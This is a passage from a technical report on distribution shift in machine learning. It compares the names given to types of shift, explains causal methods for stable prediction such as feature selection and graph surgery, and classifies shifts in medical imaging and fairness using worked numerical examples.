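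The benchmark still separates two situations that matter in practice. In its covariate splits, the test data contain colours that were absent from training, while in its concept splits, familiar colours appear with different digits. For molecules grouped by size, the DIR method compared well with others on the concept split but failed on the covariate split.

### Selection bias and its supposed synonym

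Moreno-Torres and colleagues insist that selection bias is a cause of shifts, not a type of shift, and they criticize an earlier paper for treating it as a synonym of covariate shift. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) still conflate the two in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*. They sort shifts by cause into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift, but they define "individual selection bias" as a difference in P(X) between domains while P(Y|X) stays the same. This is the definition of covariate shift, and it doesn't mention selection.

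The difference matters for their opening example, a classifier trained on photographs of everyday objects and tested on paintings of them. Selecting from a set of paintings never produces photographs, so weighting by inverse inclusion probabilities cannot help.

### One faulty sensor, five names

Suppose a camera's lens is damaged and records the same objects differently. González and colleagues classify partial damage to a sensor as a kind of covariate shift, noting in a footnote that Kull and Flach (2014) called this "covariate observation shift". Storkey's term for it is domain shift. Butler and colleagues use "anti-causal features shift" when imaging equipment represents the same disease differently. If the object determines the image, the damaged lens causes a concept shift under the survey's definitions.

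The first name is the riskiest because it can lead the user to rely on P(Y|X), which a change in measurement can alter. For example, if the lens darkens every picture, a dark picture is weaker evidence of night than before.

Kull and Flach introduced their name while trying to deal with such cases systematically. *Report of the First International Workshop on Learning over Multiple Contexts* (Ferri, Flach and Lachiche, 2015) describes Kull and Flach's contribution as a graph notation for types of shift, which covered known patterns and introduced new ones. A separate name for a changed observation process is more precise than "covariate shift", but it hasn't replaced the older labels.

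"Domain shift" has other meanings too. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) uses a variant of Storkey's meaning in which the change depends on the class. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* uses the name when both the features and their relation to the label change, and Butler and colleagues note that it can refer to data shifts in general. The same textbook says that covariate shift and concept shift usually imply label shift. This makes sense only if label shift means any change in P(Y), whether or not P(X|Y) is stable.

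"Conditional shift" is ambiguous because there are two conditional distributions, P(Y|X) and P(X|Y), and the name doesn't indicate which one changes. In work on anticausal prediction, P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) stays fixed.

### Statistical and causal definitions

We can apply a purely statistical definition without a graph. With enough labelled cases from both domains, we can estimate P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) and see which have changed. People who disagree about the causal direction can still agree on the result. Some guarantees don't depend on the direction either. For example, the derivation of importance weighting uses only the stability of P(Y|X) and the support condition. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes a middle position. It says we can sometimes reason about shifts without causality, but that covariate shift is the natural assumption if X causes Y.

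But the target labels are usually missing. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* notes that, in the setting it studies, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from prior probability shift. Tasche observes that estimates under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously. For the disease test, they were 30% and 10%. He recommends models for prior probability shift if the class causes the features, so causal knowledge settles which assumption to use.

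Even with labels, two statistical definitions can fit the same shift. González and colleagues describe two classes whose values lie in separate ranges. When the class frequencies change, P(X|Y) stays the same, and so does P(Y|X), because every value still belongs to only one class. The shift is therefore both a prior probability shift and a covariate shift. They avoid the overlap by requiring P(X|Y) to change under covariate shift. A causal definition needs no extra condition, because D points into Y in one case and into X in the other. (Such perfectly separated classes violate faithfulness, which is why the earlier table of four shifts doesn't show the overlap.)

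Statistical names also depend on the model's inputs. Covariate shift may not persist when the features contain less information, a question that *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines. The smoking ban is a covariate shift for a model whose inputs include whether each person smokes. If age is the only input, P(Y|X) changes, because the cancer rate at a given age falls. In the full graph, both shifts result from a change in smoking. But if the graph omits smoking, the mechanism for cancer will appear to change too, so how well a causal definition works depends on which variables the graph includes.

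The best argument for causal definitions is that the same statistical change can have several causes with different remedies. Butler and colleagues mention the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, in which better diagnostic tools change patients' recorded disease stage but not their health or treatment. Suppose 100 cancer patients are classified as early-stage, but old scans missed that the cancer had spread in 20 of them. Of those 20, 50% survive, compared with 90% of the other 80. Another 80 patients are classified as late-stage, and 25% of them survive. With a new scanner, doctors move the 20 misclassified patients to the late-stage group.

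| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, early stage | 82% | 90% |
| Survival, late stage | 25% | 30% |
| Survival, all patients | 57% | 57% |

P(survival | stage) has risen in both stages although nobody lives longer. A hospital that mistook this for a change in how the disease responds to treatment might credit its doctors for the rise. The correct fix is to make the stages comparable.

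Causal definitions can also separate changes within a single mechanism. Subbaswamy and colleagues distinguish arbitrary changes in P(V | direct causes of V) from two more specific kinds. A mean shift changes only the intercept of a linear equation for V, and an edge-strength shift changes the direct effect of one cause on V. If a thermometer starts to read half a degree too high, the change is a mean shift, and subtracting half a degree from each reading corrects it.

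Michel sorts existing schemes into "mechanistic" and "causal" ones, but uses both words differently than this report does. A mechanistic scheme classifies shifts by which factor of the joint distribution changes, so it is statistical. A causal scheme classifies them by the real-world event behind them, such as the passage of time or the way people collected the data, and need not involve a graph.

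The names are unreliable, so it is safer to check which quantities a paper holds fixed. The table gives one meaning for each name and lists other names for the same shift.

| Name | Fixed | Changed | Implied direction | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | X → Y, unless selection on X caused it | population drift, virtual shift, individual selection bias |
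| Label shift | P(X given Y) | P(Y) | Y → X, unless selection on Y caused it | prior probability shift, target shift, global drift |
| Concept shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | X → Y | concept drift, functional relation change, class definition change |
| Conditional shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Y → X | anti-causal features shift, concept shift in a Y → X problem |
| Generalized target shift | none of the four distributions | P(Y) and P(X given Y) | Y → X | joint shift |
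| Measurement change | P(Y given x0), where x0 is the true quantity | how x records x0 | x0 → x | domain shift, covariate observation shift |
| Source component shift | P(X, Y) within each group | proportions of the groups | none | subpopulation shift |
| Changed spurious correlation | the label's causal relations to the features of interest | P(Y given A), where A is the attribute | none | concept shift in some benchmarks |
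| Selection bias | P(X, Y) in the population | which cases enter the dataset | none | sample selection bias |

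## Choosing features and removing mechanisms for stable prediction

Most of the corrections in the earlier sections need some data from the target. A company building a diagnostic model for hospitals it hasn't yet found has no such data, but it may know the causal graph and which mechanisms are likely to differ between hospitals. It can then look for a predictor that doesn't depend on those mechanisms.

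Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, discuss a model that needed this kind of correction. From data on hospital patients with pneumonia, it learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital tended to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. This association is dangerous in a model meant for deciding which patients to admit.

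Here D points into intensive care, because admission policies vary. If asthma is the only feature, the path D → intensive care → death is open. Adding intensive care as a feature blocks it, provided doctors don't also choose patients for intensive care by unrecorded signs of severity. (Nobody knows at admission whether a patient will end up in intensive care, but such a model could estimate the risk with and without it.)

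### Searching for stable feature sets

By the stability rule, P(Y|Z) is stable if Z d-separates D from Y. To select features, we find all such sets Z and keep the one that predicts Y best in the source. If we know the graph, we can check each set directly, but ten features give 1,024 sets and thirty give over a billion.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, use labelled data from several sources instead of the graph. For each set of features, they fit one linear regression to the combined data and test whether its errors have the same distribution in every source. They then choose the set that passes this test with the lowest error on held-out data. If there are too many sets to try, they use a greedy search.

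The chosen set can include effects of Y as well as causes. Invariant causal prediction, a related method, is designed to find the causes of Y, so it keeps only the features that belong to every stable set. If all the sources are identical, every set passes the stability test, including the empty one. Invariant causal prediction then uses no features, while the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues uses all of them.

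If P(Y|Z) is also the same in the target, predicting Y from Z alone minimizes the worst-case squared error over all targets that share this conditional distribution. Roughly, in some of those targets the other features add no information about Y beyond what Z provides, so using them can't reduce the error there and may increase it.

But the sources can share something that the target doesn't. If every source hospital prescribes a drug by the same rule, the prescription will look like a stable feature, but it won't be stable at a hospital with a different rule. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that the source data can't be used to test the assumption that what is stable across the sources is also stable in the target. Passing the stability test on the source data is also weak evidence of stability. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, ran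 the method on simulated data in which only the empty set of features was stable, and it chose all the features in 70% of 500 runs.

Magliacane and colleagues don't assume that stability across sources extends to the target. They combine labelled source data with unlabelled target data and work out which sets must be stable, without knowing the full graph. In their mouse example, A → Y → B are blood measurements and the target mice have received a drug. Suppose the source mice had also received varying doses of another drug, and the source data show three things:

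- The dose is related to Y.
- The dose is unrelated to Y among mice with the same A.
- The dose is unrelated to B among mice with the same Y.

The second finding rules out a hidden common cause of A and Y, because if there were one, conditioning on A would link the dose to Y. The third finding shows that B is an effect of Y and not another route from the new drug to Y. If the new drug doesn't act on Y directly, it can only affect Y through A, so P(Y|A) is stable. This conclusion also requires faithfulness and that independences involving Y in the source persist in the target.

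An automated theorem prover does this reasoning for larger problems. The method ranks the feature sets by their error in the source, then uses the first one the prover can show to be stable. If the prover can't show that any set is stable, the method makes no prediction.

The method gave an answer for 121 of 200 simulated systems, each with three measured variables. When the interventions were large, it had smaller errors than ordinary feature selection, but it seemed to do worse when the target closely resembled the sources. On measurements of mice with single genes switched off, it gave no answer in 170 of 1,000 tasks and performed about as well as ordinary feature selection in the rest. It could handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

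Magliacane and colleagues explain the trade-off by splitting the prediction error into two biases. Transfer bias arises when P(Y|Z) differs between the source and the target. Incomplete-information bias arises when Z leaves out useful features. A stable set has no transfer bias, but its incomplete-information bias can be large enough that an unstable set predicts better.

### Removing a mechanism

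Sometimes the only stable set is empty. In an example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, smoking (K) causes lung cancer (T), and doctors prescribe aspirin (A) to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. Cancer causes chest pain (C) and aspirin relieves it. Nobody has recorded who smokes, and the prescribing policy differs between hospitals:

K → T → C, K → A → C, D → A

We want to predict cancer (T) from aspirin (A) and chest pain. Conditioning on aspirin opens the path D → A ← K → T. Conditioning on chest pain also opens it, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin. The only stable distribution we can use is therefore P(T), which gives every patient the same risk.

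Graph surgery keeps more information by removing the prescribing policy from the model. The joint distribution is P(K) · P(T|K) · P(A|K) · P(C|T, A). Intervening on aspirin deletes the factor P(A|K), and summing over smoking leaves

P(T, C | do(A)) = P(T) · P(C|T, A)

We then rescale so that the probabilities of having and not having cancer add up to one:

P(T | do(A), C) ∝ P(T) · P(C|T, A)

Neither factor on the right depends on the policy, and we can estimate both without knowing who smokes. The intervention is hypothetical, so nobody's treatment changes. For a patient who takes aspirin, the formula accounts for aspirin's effect of dulling pain but doesn't use the prescription as evidence about smoking.

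Take some invented numbers. Half of the patients smoke, and 40% of smokers and 10% of others have cancer, so the overall rate is 25%. Among aspirin users, 40% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. The surgery estimate for an aspirin user with chest pain is

0.25 · 0.4 / (0.25 · 0.4 + 0.75 · 0.1) = 0.57

In the source, 90% of smokers and 10% of others take aspirin. In the target, the policy is reversed.

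| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer among aspirin users | 37% | 13% |
| Cancer among aspirin users with chest pain | 70% | 37% |
| Surgery estimate for aspirin users with chest pain | 57% | 57% |

The surgery estimate is stable, but it is wrong in both hospitals. It would be right in a hospital where aspirin use is unrelated to smoking. Depending on the policy, the true risk for these patients can be anywhere from 31% to 73%. In the target, the overall rate of 25% is closer to the true risk than the surgery estimate is.

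To compare the predictors for all patients, suppose that chest pain is twice as common without aspirin, occurring in 80% of patients who have cancer and 20% of those who don't. The table shows Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer). Lower scores are better.

| Predictor | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| P(T given A, C), learned in the source | 0.147 | 0.176 |
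| Graph surgery | 0.159 | 0.139 |
| 25% for everyone | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Best possible in that hospital | 0.147 | 0.128 |

Surgery loses a little accuracy in the source and gains more in the target. Its error also varies between the hospitals, because stable predictions don't imply stable accuracy.

### Finding and estimating the formula

M denotes the features whose mechanisms may change. Surgery predicts Y from P(Y | do(M), Z), where Z contains other features. The intervention deletes every arrow into M, including those from D. This disconnects D from Y, so the distribution is stable. If D points into a hidden variable, the observed variables that the hidden variable affects count as part of M, since we can only intervene on what we observe.

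The next step is identification, which means expressing the interventional distribution through distributions of the observed variables. In the aspirin example, the hidden variable simply drops out when we sum over it. In other graphs the formula is less obvious. Suppose smoking leaves tar in the lungs and tar causes cancer, while a hidden gene influences both smoking and cancer. If smoking habits change, no set of features is stable, not even the empty one. Surgery still finds a stable distribution:

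P(cancer | do(smoking), tar) = Σ P(cancer | s, tar) · P(s)

where s is smoking status. Suppose half of the source population smokes, and heavy tar deposits go with a cancer rate of 40% in smokers and 20% in non-smokers. The surgery estimate for someone with heavy tar is 30%. If 90% of people with heavy tar smoke, the observed rate among them is 38%, but part of that reflects the gene.

Subbaswamy and colleagues use an existing procedure, the ID algorithm, to find such formulas. It groups the variables that hidden common causes connect and tries to derive a factor for each group. If the graph permits a formula, the algorithm finds one, and otherwise it fails. (Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of transportability asks a related question, namely when we can transfer a causal effect measured in one population to another.)

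Because identification can fail for a large Z and succeed for a smaller one, the method tries every subset of the features outside M. Of the formulas it finds, it keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out source data. Every stable feature set corresponds to some surgery formula, so surgery succeeds whenever feature selection does. It also succeeds in some cases where feature selection fails, such as the aspirin example.

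We can estimate the factors with any statistical model. For the aspirin example, we could use the overall cancer rate for P(T) and a logistic regression for P(C|T, A). If we have recorded all the direct causes of M, we can instead weight each source case by 1/P(M | its direct causes) and train an ordinary classifier. In the weighted data, M behaves as if it had been assigned uniformly at random. Weighting wouldn't work for the aspirin example, because we don't know who smokes.

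Surgery can even handle a change in the label's own mechanism, which no feature set can. It deletes that mechanism too and predicts only from effects of the label. For the disease test from the earlier sections, a positive result gives

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%

at every disease rate. This amounts to assuming that half of the people tested are ill. At a disease rate of 10%, the true risk is 33%, so the stable prediction is badly wrong. Partial invariance instead re-estimates the part that changed from unlabelled target data.

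### Experiments with surgery

Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the aspirin graph with linear equations and Gaussian noise, and varied how strongly smoking influences aspirin use. Ordinary regression was the most accurate method near the training environments, but its error grew quickly further from them, while the error of surgery stayed constant. In a linear model, surgery subtracts aspirin's effect from the pain score and predicts cancer from the remainder, and the policy affects neither the remainder nor cancer. The Brier score changed in the binary example because that example has no such subtraction.

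They also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on three seasons and testing on the fourth, separately for each of two years. They didn't know the true graph, so they drew a plausible one in which the seasons change the mechanisms for temperature, humidity and wind. Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests. Anchor regression, which protects against shifts up to a chosen size, was best or tied for best in the other five.

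The squared error, averaged over the eight tests, was 33.5 for anchor regression, 33.9 for ordinary regression, 34.7 for surgery and 38.3 for the feature selection method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that surgery tended to beat ordinary regression in the harder seasons, but in one of those seasons it had the largest error of the four methods (54.8, compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression). These results fit the idea that surgery can beat feature selection, but they don't show that it improves on ordinary regression, which ignores the shift.

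### Three kinds of stable distribution

In their 2022 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues arrange stable distributions in a hierarchy, according to how precisely each kind can remove an unstable arrow.

| Kind | Predicts Y from | Effect on the graph | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | features as observed | blocks whole paths | source data |
| Interventional | features, with do(M) | deletes every arrow into M | an identifiable formula |
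| Counterfactual | values that features would have had | can delete or replace a single arrow | usually also the form of the equations |

Suppose doctors give more of a drug to patients with a certain disease, and the size of this increase varies between hospitals. They also give more to frail patients, who are more likely to have the disease, but nobody records frailty. If we condition on the dose, the prediction depends on the hospital. Intervening on the dose removes this dependence, but it also deletes the arrow from frailty to dose, which carries some stable information about the disease. A counterfactual distribution deletes only the arrow from disease to dose, by using the dose each patient would have received without the disease.

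That dose is hard to obtain because calculating it requires the diagnosis we are trying to make. If the disease adds 20 mg, we have to subtract 20 mg for ill patients and nothing for healthy ones. A more precise operation on the graph therefore doesn't always give a usable predictor.

The hierarchy is nested, since we can rewrite every stable observational distribution as an interventional one and every stable interventional distribution as a counterfactual one. So if no stable counterfactual distribution exists, no stable distribution of the other two kinds exists either. But no known algorithm is guaranteed to find a stable counterfactual distribution when one exists.

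### Worst-case performance

A stable predictor may not have the lowest worst-case error. The 2022 paper uses a game to find the predictor that does. A modeller chooses an environment to train in, and an opponent chooses the target environment. All environments share the same graph and differ only in the mechanism of one feature, M. If the loss has an upper limit, the modeller's best choice is the environment whose own best predictor has the largest error.

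Surgery corresponds to training in an environment where M is assigned uniformly at random. The predictor with the best worst-case performance is a counterfactual one, which replaces the mechanism of M with the one that makes prediction hardest. The paper uses an example with three binary variables to prove that the two predictors can differ. Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and M depends on Y in a way that varies between environments. Z is always 1 if M differs from Y, and is 1 half the time if M equals Y.

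When Z = 0, Y equals M. When Z = 1, surgery gives a probability of 1/3 that Y equals M, and the predictor with the lowest worst-case error gives about 0.41. Surgery has a Brier score of 0.11 if M never equals Y and 0.22 if it always does, while the second predictor scores 0.17 in every environment. But if the share of cases where M equals Y is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, surgery has a slightly lower average error (0.167 compared with 0.172).

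Subbaswamy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they predicted sepsis using data from 278,947 emergency department visits. Whether a patient has a lactate test result helps predict sepsis, but this relationship is unstable because hospitals have different rules for ordering the test. The researchers reweighted the test set to imitate hospitals with other rules. The observational model left out everything about the lactate test, the interventional one used weights to remove the ordering rule, and the counterfactual one was trained against the hardest rule that the search found.

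All three models did better than an ordinary model when the ordering rule differed enough from the original. The counterfactual model had the best worst-case Brier score by a small margin, but the interventional model may have been better on average. Under log loss, which has no upper limit, the counterfactual model was worse than the interventional one. The simulated hospitals all followed the graph the researchers assumed, so the experiment doesn't show how the models perform if the graph is wrong.

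### When the graph is wrong or the formula doesn't exist

Reversing one arrow can change which predictor is stable. Suppose doctors prescribe aspirin because patients have chest pain, and the aspirin doesn't relieve it. The arrow then runs C → A, and conditioning on aspirin opens the path D → A ← C. P(C|T, A) therefore depends on the prescribing policy, so the surgery formula would no longer be stable. We should instead drop aspirin as a feature and use P(T|C), which was unstable in the original graph.

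An unrecorded common cause can make the interventional distribution unidentifiable. For example, heart disease is a reason to prescribe aspirin and can also cause chest pain. If heart disease isn't recorded, the source data can't separate its effect on chest pain from aspirin's. Graph surgery then has no formula that uses chest pain, so it predicts a 25% risk for everyone.

Both problems can arise in a realistic example from Butler and colleagues (2026), predicting whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. The available features are p-tau217, a biomarker of Alzheimer's disease, and whether the patient takes donepezil, which treats the disease's symptoms. Some clinics prescribe donepezil early, and others only when symptoms are advanced. A model trained at a clinic that prescribes it late would associate a prescription with imminent decline, and would overestimate the risk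 for patients at a clinic that prescribes it early. Butler and colleagues therefore recommend using only the biomarker.

Leaving out the prescription gives stable predictions if donepezil has no effect on later severity, which is a medical assumption. If the drug does have an effect, leaving out the prescription keeps open the path from the clinic's policy through the drug to severity. Including it opens another path, because hidden brain degeneration influences both the prescription and severity. Graph surgery doesn't help either, because this hidden cause makes the drug's effect unidentifiable.

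If we are unsure of the graph, we can try to learn it from data, but usually several graphs fit equally well. The 2022 paper suggests looking for a distribution that is stable in all of them. We could instead fit a separate model for each graph, but then only data from a new environment can show which models are stable.

### When instability is worth accepting

Even with the right graph, the information that a stable predictor gives up may be worth more than the protection it gains. In their 2019 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues used the bicycle data again, this time training on one season and testing on the other three. They compared a model using all the weather features with one using only humidity and wind speed, which a search had found to be stable. In new seasons, the stable model's average squared error was 58, compared with 51 for the full model. But the full model's errors varied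 over a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model.

Which matters more depends on how much the environments vary. In a simulation from the same paper, one unstable coefficient was 5 in the source and varied around 5 in the targets. The unstable predictor had the lower average error when the coefficient's standard deviation was below about 3, but its worst error was always larger. The paper suggests starting with the stable features and adding unstable ones as long as they lower the average error over the environments we expect. This requires a probability distribution over future environments, which may be hard to justify.

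Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a case where one feature is an effect of Y, and the strength of that effect varies at random between environments. If the strength averages zero, leaving the feature out is at least as good on average as pooling the sources and using every feature. If the average isn't zero, including the feature can help as long as the strength doesn't vary too much. Butler and colleagues recommend using stable features as a baseline and running stress tests to measure how much a change in the other features would worsen a model's predictions.

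A few target labels can make the unstable features useful again. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat these features as missing data in the source cases and fit one joint Gaussian distribution to the source and target cases together. The source cases help estimate the stable relations, while only the target cases show how the unstable features relate to the label. The researchers give no guarantees for this method.

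## Classifying shifts in medical imaging

Choosing stable features one by one works for a table of blood tests, but a single pixel in a scan has no causal meaning on its own. Castro and colleagues therefore treat the whole image as one variable, X, and the annotation the model must predict as another, Y. They first determine which causes the other, then identify which part of the causal model changed between datasets.

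### How the label's origin sets the arrow

One way to find the causal direction between an image (X) and its annotation (Y) is to imagine that someone edits the image digitally before it is annotated. If the edit could have changed the annotation, the image causes the annotation. A radiologist outlining a tumour would draw a different line if the edit moved the tumour's edge, so segmentation is causal prediction (X → Y). A laboratory examining biopsy tissue would report the same result even if the scan were edited. That result is a proxy for the disease, which affects how the image looks, so predicting the result from the image is anticausal (Y → X).

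The same images can belong to a causal or an anticausal task, depending on the label. In one of Castro and colleagues' two main examples, a model classifies magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions. The task is anticausal if the label is a biopsy result for melanoma, but causal if it is a dermatologist's visual rating of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant".

A change in the disease rate affects the model differently depending on where the label comes from. Suppose 80% of melanomas and 10% of harmless lesions have an irregular border, and a dermatologist who looks only at the border rates 90% of irregular lesions as suspicious. Suppose also that melanomas make up 20% of lesions in the source data but only 5% in the target data.

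| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 20% | 5% |
| Irregular border | 24% | 13.5% |
| Melanoma on biopsy, given an irregular border | 67% | 30% |
| Rated suspicious, given an irregular border | 90% | 90% |

A model of the biopsy results needs the correction for label shift, while a model of the ratings needs no correction. (This assumes that the dermatologist stays equally vigilant as melanoma becomes rarer, which the research on visual search gives some reason to doubt.)

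The second model is stable only because it has the more modest goal of reproducing the dermatologist's ratings, errors included. Likewise, a model trained on hand-drawn outlines learns how people draw them, which may differ from where the tumour really ends. *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), a paper on pooling scarce segmentation data, agrees, and also concludes that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, is in theory not enough to solve the shortage of labels. Castro and colleagues take the opposite view on augmentation, and their argument seems better. Rotating a scan together with its outline gives the model information about P(Y|X), namely that a rotated tumour gets a rotated outline. Their doubts are about extra scans without outlines, which carry information only about P(X).

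### Where the change enters

Castro and colleagues add a variable Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image X is an imperfect measurement of Z. Causal tasks have the graph Z → X → Y, and anticausal tasks have Y → Z → X. Including Z lets researchers distinguish a new kind of patient from a new kind of scanner.

| Shift | Graph | Changed distribution | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
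| Population | D → Z → X → Y | P(Z) | patients of different ages |
| Annotation | Z → X → Y ← D | P(Y given X) | trainees draw the outlines instead of senior radiologists |
| Prevalence | D → Y → Z → X | P(Y) | the disease is rarer |
| Manifestation | Y → Z → X, D → Z | P(Z given Y) | the same disease affects the anatomy differently |
| Acquisition | Z → X ← D, in either kind of task | P(X given Z) | a scanner with lower resolution |

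These correspond roughly to covariate shift, concept shift, label shift, conditional shift and Storkey's domain shift, in that order.

Acquisition shift can occur in both causal and anticausal tasks, but its effect differs between them. In an anticausal task, a new scanner can change the probability of disease given the image, like the measurement changes discussed earlier. In a segmentation task, which is causal, the radiologist outlines whatever the new scanner shows. Conditioning on the image then blocks the only path from D to Y, so P(Y|X) is stable and the shift is an ordinary covariate shift. The outlines may still match the anatomy less accurately.

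Castro and colleagues' other main example is a model that outlines prostate tumours to plan radiotherapy. Its training data are research scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner, and the patients are mostly younger men. The clinics that will use it have 1.5-tesla scanners and patients of different ages, which causes both an acquisition shift and a population shift. If the basic graph is right, neither shift changes P(Y|X), and the main danger is that the training data include few images like the new ones.

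But the radiologists may know the tumour's grade and let it influence where they draw the outline. Castro and colleagues would then add an arrow from the cancer to the outline. They point out that the task is still causal. But it may no longer be stable, because if the mix of grades differs between the hospitals, the path D → grade → outline stays open even when the model has the image. Giving the model the grade as an input would block that path.

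The two shifts can also produce a spurious correlation. Suppose 20% of the scans in a sharp research dataset come from men with cancer, compared with 50% in a blurrier clinical dataset. If developers pool the datasets, blur will predict cancer in the combined data, even if blur and cancer are unrelated within each hospital. Castro and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data could learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

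### How images enter the dataset

Inclusion in an imaging dataset can depend on the image, the label or both. Researchers select on the image when they discard noisy scans, and on the label when they balance the classes or, less obviously, when they train a segmentation model only on image patches that contain tumour. Curated benchmarks often select on both.

Castro and colleagues compare discarding noisy scans to an acquisition shift. The comparison is inexact for diagnostic tasks, because selecting scans based on the image alone leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, while a new scanner may change it.

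The skin lesion data are a selected sample too, since dermatologists order a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious. Castro and colleagues treat this as selection on the image, so P(Y|X) should be the same in the dataset as among all lesions. That is too optimistic, because the dataset excludes lesions that never look suspicious and so can't show how many of them are melanomas. Dermatologists may also order a biopsy because of information outside the image, such as a patient's remark that a mole has been growing. Inclusion would then depend on something that also predicts melanoma.

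Selection on the imaging settings can also bias a model. In the tumour example that Dockès and colleagues simulated, a model trained on a dataset with too few low doses of contrast agent underestimates tumour volume. If volume and dose are normally distributed with equal variance and the noise is negligible, selection that raises the average dose by one unit without changing its spread lowers the expected volume at every scan value by half a unit. A model that also receives the dose as an input avoids this error.

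When a variable such as age differs between datasets, researchers sometimes try to remove its influence from the features. Dockès and colleagues simulated a case in which this backfired. Age affected both the features and the risk of disease, so removing its effect also removed most of what separated ill people from healthy ones.

They found the same problem when they predicted whether participants in the UK Biobank smoked, using 29 features such as lung function and coffee intake. They drew a young sample, with 90% of people from the youngest fifth of participants and 10% from the oldest fifth, and an old sample with the proportions reversed. They trained on about 90,000 people and tested on about 9,000, in all four combinations of young and old. Removing the effect of age made predictions worse in every combination, including those without a shift. Importance weights helped a linear model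 when the ages differed but harmed a more flexible one. The evidence for imaging is indirect because these features weren't images, but the reasoning applies to images too. Castro and colleagues recommend giving the model the patient's age along with the image if ages differ between sites, since this blocks the path from site through age to image.

### Labels that mix judgement with pathology

The editing test gives a clear answer only if the label has a single origin. Labels taken from radiology reports may have more than one, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the scan. Castro and colleagues also consider an experienced reader whose diagnoses are nearly identical to biopsy results. Editing the images would change those diagnoses, but they might still serve as a substitute for the truth, which would make the task anticausal. Castro and colleagues conclude that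 there may be no single correct graph, so researchers should investigate how the labels arose and state which graph they assume.

How much the choice matters depends on how often the person reading the image is wrong. In the skin lesion example, the dermatologist might also rate 5% of lesions with a regular border as suspicious. Every suspicious lesion gets a biopsy, and the dataset records all the others as harmless. The recorded label then depends on both the image and the disease.

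Among lesions with an irregular border, the share recorded as melanoma falls from 60% in the source to 27% in the target, so P(Y|X) changes. P(X|Y) also changes slightly. The share of irregular borders among lesions recorded as harmless falls from 11.2% to 10.3%, because fewer of them are missed melanomas. The label-shift correction would therefore give 25% instead of the actual 27%. Treating these labels as biopsy results is a tolerable approximation for predicting the recorded label, but treating them as pure ratings would be badly wrong, and neither choice recovers the missed melanomas.

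### Differences between groups of patients

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of analysis to groups within a dataset, defined by an attribute such as age, sex, race or location. An image usually contains signs of both the attribute and the disease. In an unbiased dataset, signs of the attribute add nothing to the prediction once the model has the signs of the disease. They become useful if the attribute is linked to how common the disease is, how it looks or how people label it.

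| Disparity | Difference that should persist | Difference that should not | Remedy for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common at older ages | unequal access to dermatology clinics distorts the recorded rates of skin disease by race | collect more data, balance the groups or hide the attribute from the model |
| Presentation | breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease | collect better data |
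| Annotation | doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | a language model extracts labels less accurately from Spanish reports than from English ones | relabel the data consistently |

The data alone can't distinguish the two cases in each row. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will be used, and asking whether the difference would still exist there. If so, ordinary training is appropriate, and giving the model the attribute as an input may even help. For example, forcing a model for Alzheimer's disease to ignore age would discard a real risk factor.

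A remedy for one type of shift can fail on another. Suppose 20% of patients at each of two hospitals have pneumonia, and a language model labels their scans from the written reports. It finds every case in the first hospital's English reports but only 70% in the second hospital's Spanish reports, so the second hospital's recorded rate is 14%. Balancing the classes would make the recorded rates equal, but about 7% of the second hospital's scans labelled healthy would still show pneumonia.

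Jones and colleagues also caution against judging a model only by whether it is equally accurate for every group. If a disease looks different in two groups, it may be harder to detect in one of them, even for the best possible model. They present their argument without experiments, and each of their examples contains only one biased pathway. They know of no image analysis method that can preserve one difference between groups while removing another.

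### Skin images from different clinics

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two US states to recognize 26 skin conditions, with a 27th category for everything else. They then tested it on 1,924 further cases from that service and 1,843 from Colombia, and averaged the results over ten training runs. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three.

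| | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 88.5% | 79.4% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| Ages 65 to 89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |

The largest gap between adult age groups was about 1 percentage point in the United States and 13 points in Colombia. Someone who checked the model only on American patients would have concluded that it treated age groups equally.

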